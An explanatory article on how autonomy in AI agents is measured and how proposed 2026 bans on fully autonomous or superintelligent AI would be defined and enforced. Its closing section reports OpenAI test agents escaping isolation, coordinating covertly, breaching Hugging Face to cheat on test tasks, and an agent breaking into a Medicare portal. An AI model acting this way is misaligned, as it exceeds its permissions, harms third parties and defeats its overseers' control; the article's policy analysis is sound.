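# Banning fully autonomous AI systems in law: definition and enforcement

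## What makes an AI system autonomous, and when is it fully so?

A fully autonomous AI system is, roughly, one that acts without effective human involvement. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers and legislators argued that the law should ban such systems altogether. Older rules and discussions are narrower. European data protection law restricts decisions about people that a computer makes alone, diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select their own targets, and a number of jurisdictions license driverless cars. Much of the newer interest comes from the spread of AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that they can act towards a goal as well as answer questions.

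Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding on them. Engineers have measured it on several scales, and "fully autonomous" means something different on each, which makes it hard to define what a ban would forbid.

### From model to agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, takes in text and produces more text. It cannot send an email or move money by itself. A programmer turns it into an agent by writing an ordinary program that calls the model and runs tools for it. The program sends the model a goal ("pay this month's invoices"), a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a purchase order, in a fixed format that the program can read. If the reply is a request, the program runs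 the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

In conventional payment software, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step based on the last result, so nobody knows the sequence beforehand. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes this the core of its definition, describing an agent as software that can make plans to suit its context where outcomes are uncertain. The paper also finds that the industry uses "agent" far more loosely, for anything from a single prompt and response to a customer-support system that works through many steps.

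*Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) distinguishes automated from autonomous functions in cars. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while a driver supervises. A car is autonomous when it can make decisions without the driver's input, and it may have no driver at all.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes agentic AI as a combination of language models with sensors, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. Because an agent has tools, misreading an instruction can lead it to liquidate a portfolio or erase a file system, to use Perez's examples, where a chatbot would only produce a wrong paragraph.

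Since the surrounding program runs the tools, it is also the natural place to set limits. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides its permissions, while the developer builds the model or system. The deployer can have the program hold every payment until a clerk presses a button, hold all but small payments, or let everything through. Switching between these options may take one line in a settings file and doesn't change the model.

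Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their account on this fact. They treat autonomy as a design decision and define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". To show that this decision is separate from the technology, they imagine one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, handling the same request at five levels of autonomy. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At the highest, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

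However, a system's permissions determine how autonomous it is only as long as it cannot exceed them. In July 2026, Perez recounts, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking abilities with some 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Judging those agents by their permissions would have greatly underestimated their autonomy.

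### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system decides, acts and observes the result. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A human out of the loop neither approves the system's actions nor watches to intervene.

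These positions describe individual actions better than whole systems. One agent can read emails with nobody watching, send replies while a supervisor watches, and wait for a person's approval before it spends money. Saying that a product "has a human in the loop" therefore doesn't specify which of its actions the human approves.

People also disagree about which positions count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive that Chesterman quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. Someone who defines autonomy as the absence of supervision would not call that weapon autonomous.

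A workable definition between these views is that a system is fully autonomous when no human approves its actions and nobody can count on a human to intervene before those actions take effect. This covers every system with the human out of the loop. It also covers a system with a human on the loop if the supervisor is asleep, overloaded or too slow. Whether a statute could use such a test is disputed.

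### What autonomy is not

Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. In commercial AI products, both tend to increase with autonomy, which makes the three easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others. An anti-personnel landmine, one of Chesterman's examples, operates without human control once it is in the ground, but it has almost no capability, since it cannot tell a soldier from a child. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A chatbot without tools can discuss nearly any subject but takes no action.

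The two papers on AI agents also make the distinction. Mitchell and colleagues list "versatility", the number of domains and tasks an agent can handle, separately from its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends heavily on the agent's tools. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it. An agent that has a browser and a code shell but stops to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy.

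Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when someone tries to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without human help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it counts as fully autonomous. If it fails, a user gives it more help in each later round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level of autonomy. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it is designed to wait for approval or because it is bad at the work, and the test counts both as a need for human involvement. An incompetent agent whose owner lets it control a bank account unsupervised would therefore be rated as having low autonomy, which is the wrong result for a regulator.

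### Four scales

The oldest of the scales in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, the two engineers wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In the wording in which their ten levels usually circulate:

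1. The computer offers no assistance, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
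10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The scale describes how a person and a computer divide up a single decision: who produces the options, who chooses, and who finds out afterwards. The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human learns of the action only after it is over, if at all. Full autonomy in the working sense therefore begins at level 7, since levels 8 to 10 change only what the human finds out. Aviation specialists have used the scale as intended. An article on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, argues that the old debate about keeping pilots and air traffic controllers in the loop is really about which level to choose.

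Carmakers and transport regulators use a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which measures how much of the driving and watching the road the vehicle does instead of the human. Chesterman describes its six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car assists, for instance by holding its speed. At level 2 it can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 3 the car does the monitoring, and the driver may look away but must respond when the car requests it. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a stop if the human does not respond. Level 5, "full automation", needs no human input.

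The important boundary for liability is between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road moves from the driver to the machine. Chesterman doubts that this boundary is always clear in practice. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in theory at level 2, with a safety driver on duty. The police concluded that the driver had probably been streaming a television show for the twenty minutes before the crash, as though the car were at level 3.

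The top of the SAE scale has a peculiarity that matters for any law using the word "fully". A level 4 car drives itself only under stated conditions, such as a particular city or fair weather, while a level 5 car can go wherever a human driver could. A taxi with an empty driver's seat that never leaves one city is thus at level 4. It has no less autonomy on its streets than a level 5 car would have there. What separates it from "full automation" is generality, and a law that borrowed the SAE's top level for its definition would miss every such taxi. (Licensing is the more usual legal answer to driverless cars.)

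Mitchell and colleagues instead measure how much of a program's execution the model controls. They adapt their levels from earlier work, rate them from zero to four stars, and illustrate each with a line or two of code.

- A simple processor (no stars) passes the model's output along, and the output has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router (one star) lets the model choose between paths that a programmer has written.
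- A tool call (two stars) lets the model choose a tool and the inputs for it.
- A multi-step agent (three stars) lets the model decide whether to continue and which step to take, although humans still determine which functions exist.
- A fully autonomous agent (four stars) writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives four stars to a system that alone is in control. It argues that developers should not build such systems because risks to people grow as users cede control.

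Feng and colleagues also use a five-level scale, based on the role left to the user. An operator (L1) plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares the planning and the tasks, can edit what the agent produces and can take over at any time. A consultant (L3) gives feedback and directions while the agent takes the initiative, and may be unable to take over directly. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. An observer (L5) can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues call the L5 agent fully autonomous even though a human can shut it down.

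All four scales run along a single line from human to machine. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to this line, which he traces back to Sheridan and Verplank. He proposes two dimensions instead, the level of automation and the level of human control, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. For instance, a payment agent can handle every invoice by itself while its owner keeps a spending cap and has a day to cancel any transfer. His objection is a good one, and the agent scales handle such cases poorly.

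### An invoice agent in five settings

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up purchase orders, ask an accounts clerk questions and instruct the bank. The company can run the agent in any of five settings, all using the same model.

| Setting | The clerk's part | Position in the loop | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
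|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Answers the agent's questions, comments on drafts and approves every payment | In | Multi-step agent (three stars) | Consultant (L3) |
| Limit | Approves payments above €1,000; the agent makes the rest alone | In above the limit, out below it | Multi-step agent (three stars) | Approver (L4) |
| Delay | Has one day to cancel a payment before it goes out | On | Multi-step agent (three stars) | Between approver and observer |
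| Log | Reads a record of past payments and can switch the agent off | Out | Multi-step agent (three stars) | Observer (L5) |
| Self-rewriting | Same as under "log", while the agent also writes and runs new payment rules | Out | Fully autonomous agent (four stars) | Observer (L5) |

The Mitchell scale gives the first four settings the same rating, because in each the model decides which step to take and when to stop, using functions that humans wrote. The clerk's approval does not affect the rating, which changes only when the agent starts to write its own rules. The Feng scale distinguishes the clerk's role under drafting from her role under the limit or the log, but it gives the log and self-rewriting settings the same level because her powers are the same in both. Yet under self-rewriting, the agent may remove, within days, a rule that the company set, such as never to pay a supplier without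 a purchase order.

The clearest conflict is over the log setting, in which the agent pays all the company's bills and nobody reviews the payments until the money has left. Feng and colleagues would call that agent fully autonomous, while Mitchell and colleagues would place it one level lower.

The conflict can also run the other way. Some invoices arrive as poor scans, and the agent in the drafting setting might write a short script to extract the figures. It would then fit the Mitchell table's description of the four-star level, in which the model creates and executes new code, even though the clerk still approves every payment. Elsewhere, the same paper describes a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". If the company runs the script in a sealed environment with no access to the bank, the agent does not meet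 this narrower description. Agents routinely write small scripts, so including or omitting that phrase in a definition would determine whether a great many products count as fully autonomous.

The delay setting does not fit neatly on the Feng scale. The clerk is not quite an approver, because she does not approve payments, or an observer, because she can cancel a single payment. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 describes her situation exactly. The limit setting is hard to classify because one label has to cover two kinds of payment. A human decides whether to pay an invoice of €5,000, but the agent is fully autonomous, in the working sense, when it handles one of €900. A fraudster who learns of the limit can avoid the human decision by sending six invoices for €900 each.

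Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request of the agent, human or AI. A legislature that adopted their five roles would have to write "human" instead of "user". Otherwise, if the company replaced the clerk with a second agent that hands out the work and approves the payments, the first agent would keep its level on their scale even though no human had any part in the process.

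Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy lies on a sliding scale and that researchers have not agreed on the levels. The number of levels depends on who draws them up. For cars, the US Department of Transportation published five in 2013, and the SAE published six the following year. A badly placed boundary does engineers little harm, since it only makes their work a little less clear. But a ban makes one boundary the line between legal and illegal, even though systems on either side may hardly differ. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns money alone with an L4 agent that earns it after one simple approval from its user, and judge the risks to be similar.

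So the drafters of a ban have to choose which scale to use as well as where to set the threshold on it. A ban on agents whose payments no human can stop in time would outlaw the log setting and, for small sums, the limit setting. A ban on agents that write and run their own payment rules would leave both legal.

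## Which bans have been proposed, and what would each prohibit?

Researchers who call for a ban usually object to autonomy itself, but legislators have mostly tried to ban either "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, or AI that improves itself. Under few of the 2026 bills would the ban depend on whether a human approves what the system does. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban in November, but the mayor vetoed it.

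### Three papers

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues proposes the most literal ban, under which nobody could develop a four-star agent, meaning one that writes and runs its own code beyond set constraints. A law based on this proposal would make building such an agent an offence, even if the agent had not yet done anything. It is less clear who the offender would be, because a company that deploys a three-star agent can turn it into a four-star one without changing the model, by letting it run the code it writes. To cover this case, a ban on "development" would have to treat that company as a developer. The paper does not settle this question or specify a penalty or enforcing body, because it is a position paper addressed to the field and not a draft statute.

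*AI Must Not Be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by Tosin Adewumi and colleagues, has almost the same slogan as Mitchell's paper but defines full autonomy differently. It distinguishes three levels of autonomous AI and argues for ruling out the third, which is AI that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. The invoice agent of the previous section doesn't reach that level, because even when it writes its own payment rules, it still pursues its owner's objective of paying the suppliers. A company running the agent in the self-rewriting setting could therefore break a rule based on Mitchell's paper and comply with one based on Adewumi's. Like Mitchell's, this is a position paper that leaves penalties and enforcement to others.

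An earlier proposal, by Michael Cohen and four colleagues including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, comes closer to a law. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024) addresses "long-term planning agents", which it defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. An agent designed to maximise a company's cash over ten years would count, but one that clears this month's invoices hardly would.

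Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would have regulators judge capability by the resources used in training, chiefly computing power, rather than by testing the finished agent, because a capable agent could behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The proposal restricts a design and a level of capability, although people often cite it alongside the papers on autonomy. Human approval plays no part in the definition, so a powerful long-term planner would be illegal to build even if it submitted each plan to a committee.

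### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the broadest bill in Congress on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new regulator has written safety rules.

Sanders and Casar changed their description of what their bill would ban in the three weeks between announcing and introducing it. Their first press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed systems that surpass human intelligence, systems that could overthrow governments, and systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the planned bill, defined superintelligence as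 AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release at introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, dropped "match" and described an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

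That one word matters because the earlier wording might have banned products already on sale. A chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions about as well as a professional arguably already matches people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording requires a system to outperform people in most domains, though lawyers could still argue over what counts as a domain and which people the system must outperform.

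The change to the shutdown clause matters more for a ban on autonomy. The first release's ban covered systems that can defeat their own off-switch, which no human can be relied on to stop. Both later summaries list that ability only among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new regulator would supervise. The definition does not mention human control, although the sponsors do talk about autonomy. Sanders, for example, asked in an interview whether anyone wants a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control". Under the definition, the ban would cover a system that beat humans at everything but did nothing without human approval. It would not cover an agent of ordinary ability that ran a company's bank account alone.

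The bill forbids both developing and deploying superintelligence, so it would apply from the training stage. The sponsors' summaries do not mention people who only use such a system. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban. The department would monitor frontier systems (the most capable ones) throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

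The pause would affect developers first, since nobody claims to have built a superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold at 10^25 computing operations used in training. Above that, development would stop until the department had a review process running. Whether the pause applied to the invoice agent would depend on how much computation was used to train its model, not on what the clerk does.

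A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a common term for forcing a firm to dissolve. The sponsors' own summary likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Landes advises readers to attribute the nuclear comparison to press coverage and not to the bill.

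According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He added that it would prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. In the release, he speaks of an immediate halt to AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", but the release's list of provisions has no separate entry for self-improvement. The word "immediate" suggests that the halt is part of the pause, but that is an inference from a politician's remark.

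In early December the two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were in committee. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Common Dreams had earlier quoted the sponsors as wanting the bill at the top of the party's agenda if that happened. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. They would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

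### Bans on self-improvement, and two other drafts

Representative Ro Khanna of California backs the Sanders–Casar bill and has planned his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Each ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. This description comes from *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relays a CNBC report based on Khanna's summary.

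This is the congressional proposal closest to the working sense of full autonomy, because it depends partly on who makes a change. If an engineer rewrites a model's shutdown controls, the model has not done so "on its own". But the wording might not cover the self-rewriting invoice agent. That agent might delete the company's purchase-order rule, but the rule is in the program around the model, and the model itself would stay the same. If the statute covered only models, the company could argue that nothing covered by the law had changed.

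A new federal agency would write the safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and regulate the advanced chips laboratories use. Independent auditors based inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face individual criminal penalties, as would any individual who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Developers would have to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

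Khanna says his ban would target AI that no longer depends on people to train it. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he says that nobody can build this yet and that governments should act before anyone does. The Sanders–Casar release warns that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. The two statements are compatible if partial automation is legal and complete automation is not, but the ban would then have to specify where partial automation ends. Khanna's summary, as CNBC reported it, does not specify this. On 29 September the bill was only a plan, and there is no sign that he has introduced it since.

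The newest text, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, comes from outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published this proposed statute by Hamza Chaudhry on 4 December. The Act would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems, and it would ban "the most dangerous ones outright". The Institute's short description lists cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human controls as concerns. Only the last relates to autonomy. The description does not specify whether evading control would by itself bring a system under the ban, nor does it specify any penalty, enforcing body or sponsor in Congress.

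*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, *Time*, September 2026) groups a British bill with the American effort as an attempt to ban superintelligent AI, which would make it a ban on a capability. Other measures with dramatic names, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, are not bans. That act, which two members of the US House introduced in July, would require developers to keep the means of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

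### The Bloomington ordinance

The city council of Bloomington, home to Indiana University's main campus, first took up the subject in June 2026, when it voted 9–0 for a resolution by council member Dave Rollo. According to the summary in the official record, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the resolution called for a moratorium on the development of artificial general intelligence until there was a guarantee that the technology aligned with human values and well-being. The resolution was an appeal to officials at all levels of government. In October Rollo introduced a measure with legal force, Ordinance 2026-29, and all seven members present voted to pass it on 4 November.

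The Bloomington, Indiana, ordinance bars any person or corporation from distributing a superintelligence, permitting its distribution, or deploying it into the premises of any citizen or business in the city "for any purpose". *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile RedState opinion piece, reproduces this wording from an announcement by Peter Jensen, president of the Safe AI Forever Institute. The prohibition does not mention research or training, so a laboratory could apparently build a superintelligence in Bloomington as long as nobody distributed or deployed it there. But RedState notes that a company with every server outside Indiana would break the law by letting one resident use its app.

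Under the Bloomington ban, a superintelligence must be capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and must also improve itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Requiring both makes this definition narrower than the Sanders–Casar one, which a system can meet with either of two capabilities. The Bloomington ban would therefore allow a system that far outperformed any human but could not improve itself.

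The definition in Bloomington's ordinance may have a third element. Life.ru's Russian news report *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта* says the ordinance describes superintelligence as able to change its own algorithms and work without constant human supervision. If that is right, Bloomington's council is the only legislature among these to include the absence of supervision in its definition. However, Life.ru is a weak source for an Indiana ordinance, and even by its account the system would also have to be superhuman.

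The city could impose fines of up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation. Officials could also go to court and refer some cases to the county prosecutor, according to Life.ru. The city would not have to take any of these steps. Rollo wrote in a memo to his colleagues that the ordinance would create no financial liability for the city because one section gives the city "complete enforcement discretion". The ban could expire if Indiana passed a qualifying law.

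Indiana Public Media reports that the council softened the text before the vote with two amendments. One removed possible fines for people who use such a system. Rollo explained, "We're not going after the users." The other removed a requirement that 95 per cent of eligible voters agree before the city could repeal the ban. RedState, writing five days after the vote, still describes that requirement as part of the ordinance, along with a condition that scientists first agree that the technology is safe to 99.9999 per cent certainty. Indiana Public Media interviewed Rollo about the changes, so its account is probably correct. The voter requirement would have been hard to use anyway. The city relied on Indiana's Home Rule Act, which, RedState points out, lets a city hold an election only if the state legislature has expressly authorised it.

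Rollo himself says that the ban is not currently enforceable, because experts disagree about where the threshold of superintelligence lies and when AI will reach it. He told Indiana Public Media that AI systems do a growing share of the training of new AI, and that superintelligence would appear when that share reached essentially 100 per cent, which he expects soon. This test depends on how a laboratory works, while the ordinance's depends on what the product can do, and a city council has no means of inspecting a laboratory in another state.

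A company fined $2,500 every day for a year would owe $912,500, and Rollo agrees that this would not matter to OpenAI. He wants hundreds of cities to pass the same law so that state and federal lawmakers have to address the subject. He also thinks that a local ban could give individuals grounds to seek an injunction against an AI company, and that the city can legislate because no state or federal law covers the matter. Critics online called the vote political theatre. Rollo rejects that, but he also says that enforcement was never really the point, so the law is at least partly meant to influence other governments.

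The most substantial criticism came from Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who agrees that AI needs regulation. He called the ordinance well intentioned but pointless, and compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which would leave everyone asking how strong is too strong. Indiana Public Media counts him among the experts who think AI has already reached the ordinance's threshold. If he is right, the ordinance would cover products that people in Bloomington use every day, and Rollo's reason for calling it unenforceable would be a reason to fear it. Cate would rather the city work on things it controls: a privacy ombudsman, rules for road cameras, and policies for the police and for officials who buy digital technology.

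RedState argues that an officer who saw the app open on a business computer could not tell whether the software behind it met the definition, and that the council did not explain how the city would test that software or obtain it from a company in another state. The article also defends people's freedom to run what they like on their own computers. The council has since removed the fines for users, which weakens this second objection but does not resolve the problem of evidence.

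Mayor Kerry Thomson gave similar reasons when she announced her veto on 19 November. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she acknowledged the risks of AI but said the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations, what authority it had and what enforcement would require. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. Thomson said Rollo was open to revisions and that she wanted to keep working on clear, enforceable safeguards.

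The council could override the veto on 2 December with at least six votes, as Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, so its supporters could lose one vote and still override the veto. The ban did not take effect unless the council did so.

### Which texts ban autonomy?

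A simple way to sort the proposals is by whether each ban would still apply if a competent human approved everything the system did. Those that would no longer apply are bans on autonomy, and the rest target something else.

| Text | What brings a system under the ban | What the text bans | Would human approval of every action lift the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running its own code beyond set constraints | Autonomy, measured by the model's control of the program | Not on the four-star scale, which ignores approvals |
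| Adewumi and colleagues | Developing its own objectives without responsible human oversight | Autonomy | Probably |
| Cohen and colleagues | Planning towards a goal over a long horizon, with enough capability | A capability and a design | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, in the release that Orlando Advocate reprints | Exceeding humans across most domains, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | A capability | No |
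| Khanna's planned bill | Recursive self-improvement, or changing its own objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Self-modification | Perhaps, for changes that a human authorises |
| Future of Life Institute | Being among "the most dangerous" systems | Unclear from the Institute's description | Unclear |
| British bill | Superintelligence | A capability | Probably not |
| Bloomington ordinance | Vastly outperforming any human and improving itself | A capability combined with self-modification | Probably not, unless the definition requires a lack of supervision |

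## What are the arguments for and against an outright ban?

The best-known argument for banning autonomy itself, as opposed to a level of capability, comes from Mitchell and colleagues. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. The more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. Some of the resulting harms, above all deaths, cannot be undone.
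3. Full autonomy brings no clear benefit that would justify those harms.
4. Therefore developers should not take the last step to full autonomy, and should build agents that leave humans some control.

Mitchell and colleagues only imply the second premise. They treat safety as the gravest concern because it affects human life, and they close with a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error, and nobody could have recalled a missile launched in reply.

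### Does risk follow autonomy?

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues gathered claims about agents from research papers, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the claims under fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each value. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the premise rests on reasoning rather than accident figures.

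Part of the reasoning is hard to dispute, because an early mistake carries through to later steps if nobody checks the intermediate ones. But one of the paper's own examples points to a different cause of risk, which is what the agent can access. Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent with access to a bank account would be in a position to drain it. The harm depends on how much money is in the account. Suppose the invoice agent runs in the log setting, where nobody reviews payments until the money has left. If the account holds €500, that is the most the agent can lose, but the same agent with the same autonomy can bankrupt the company if the account holds all its reserves. A self-rewriting agent that pays imaginary invoices on a sealed computer can't hurt anyone.

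The expected harm from an AI system depends on how often it errs, what it can affect, how much damage an error does there, and whether someone catches the error in time. Autonomy directly changes only the last of these factors.

Mitchell and colleagues answer this in their discussion of security. At every level below the top, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can block actions such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that its developers did not foresee, so the deployer no longer fully decides what the agent can reach. This also explains why they draw the line at the last step, even though they think risk rises along the whole scale. However, the answer applies only to capable agents, since a weak one can write and run new code without getting past its restrictions. It therefore supports only the narrower premise that a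 capable agent that nobody can stop in time may extend its own reach.

The second premise is true of missiles and surgery but not of everything an agent does. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and an office can restore a deleted file from a backup. Irreversibility alone supports a rule that a human must decide before any irreversible act, which is much narrower than a ban on fully autonomous agents. Justifying the ban also requires believing that nobody can tell beforehand which acts are dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues believe something like this, because steps that each look safe can combine into a harmful whole.

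The third premise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists assistance and efficiency among the benefits that can grow with autonomy. Both can be true if agents one level below the top already provide nearly all of the benefit. That may be the case for booking meetings, but it is doubtful for data analysis, where agents do much of their work by writing and running scripts.

### What happened in 2026

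Supporters of the bans can now point to events as well as reasoning. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders' office cited recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify his bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) connects the British bill to the same series of incidents.

The most serious was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems. No human had directed them to break into either company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by looking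 for answers to test tasks that no model had ever solved.

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some gaps and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests.

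Most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its staff, although what it has admitted is unflattering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood Research (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the data came from a single week.

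The Australian case began with a much more ordinary task: in June, an OpenAI agent under evaluation was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past runs. Apparently nobody on either side had known about it for almost two months. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at the agency that runs Medicare, and staff opened the message the next day. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light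 without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

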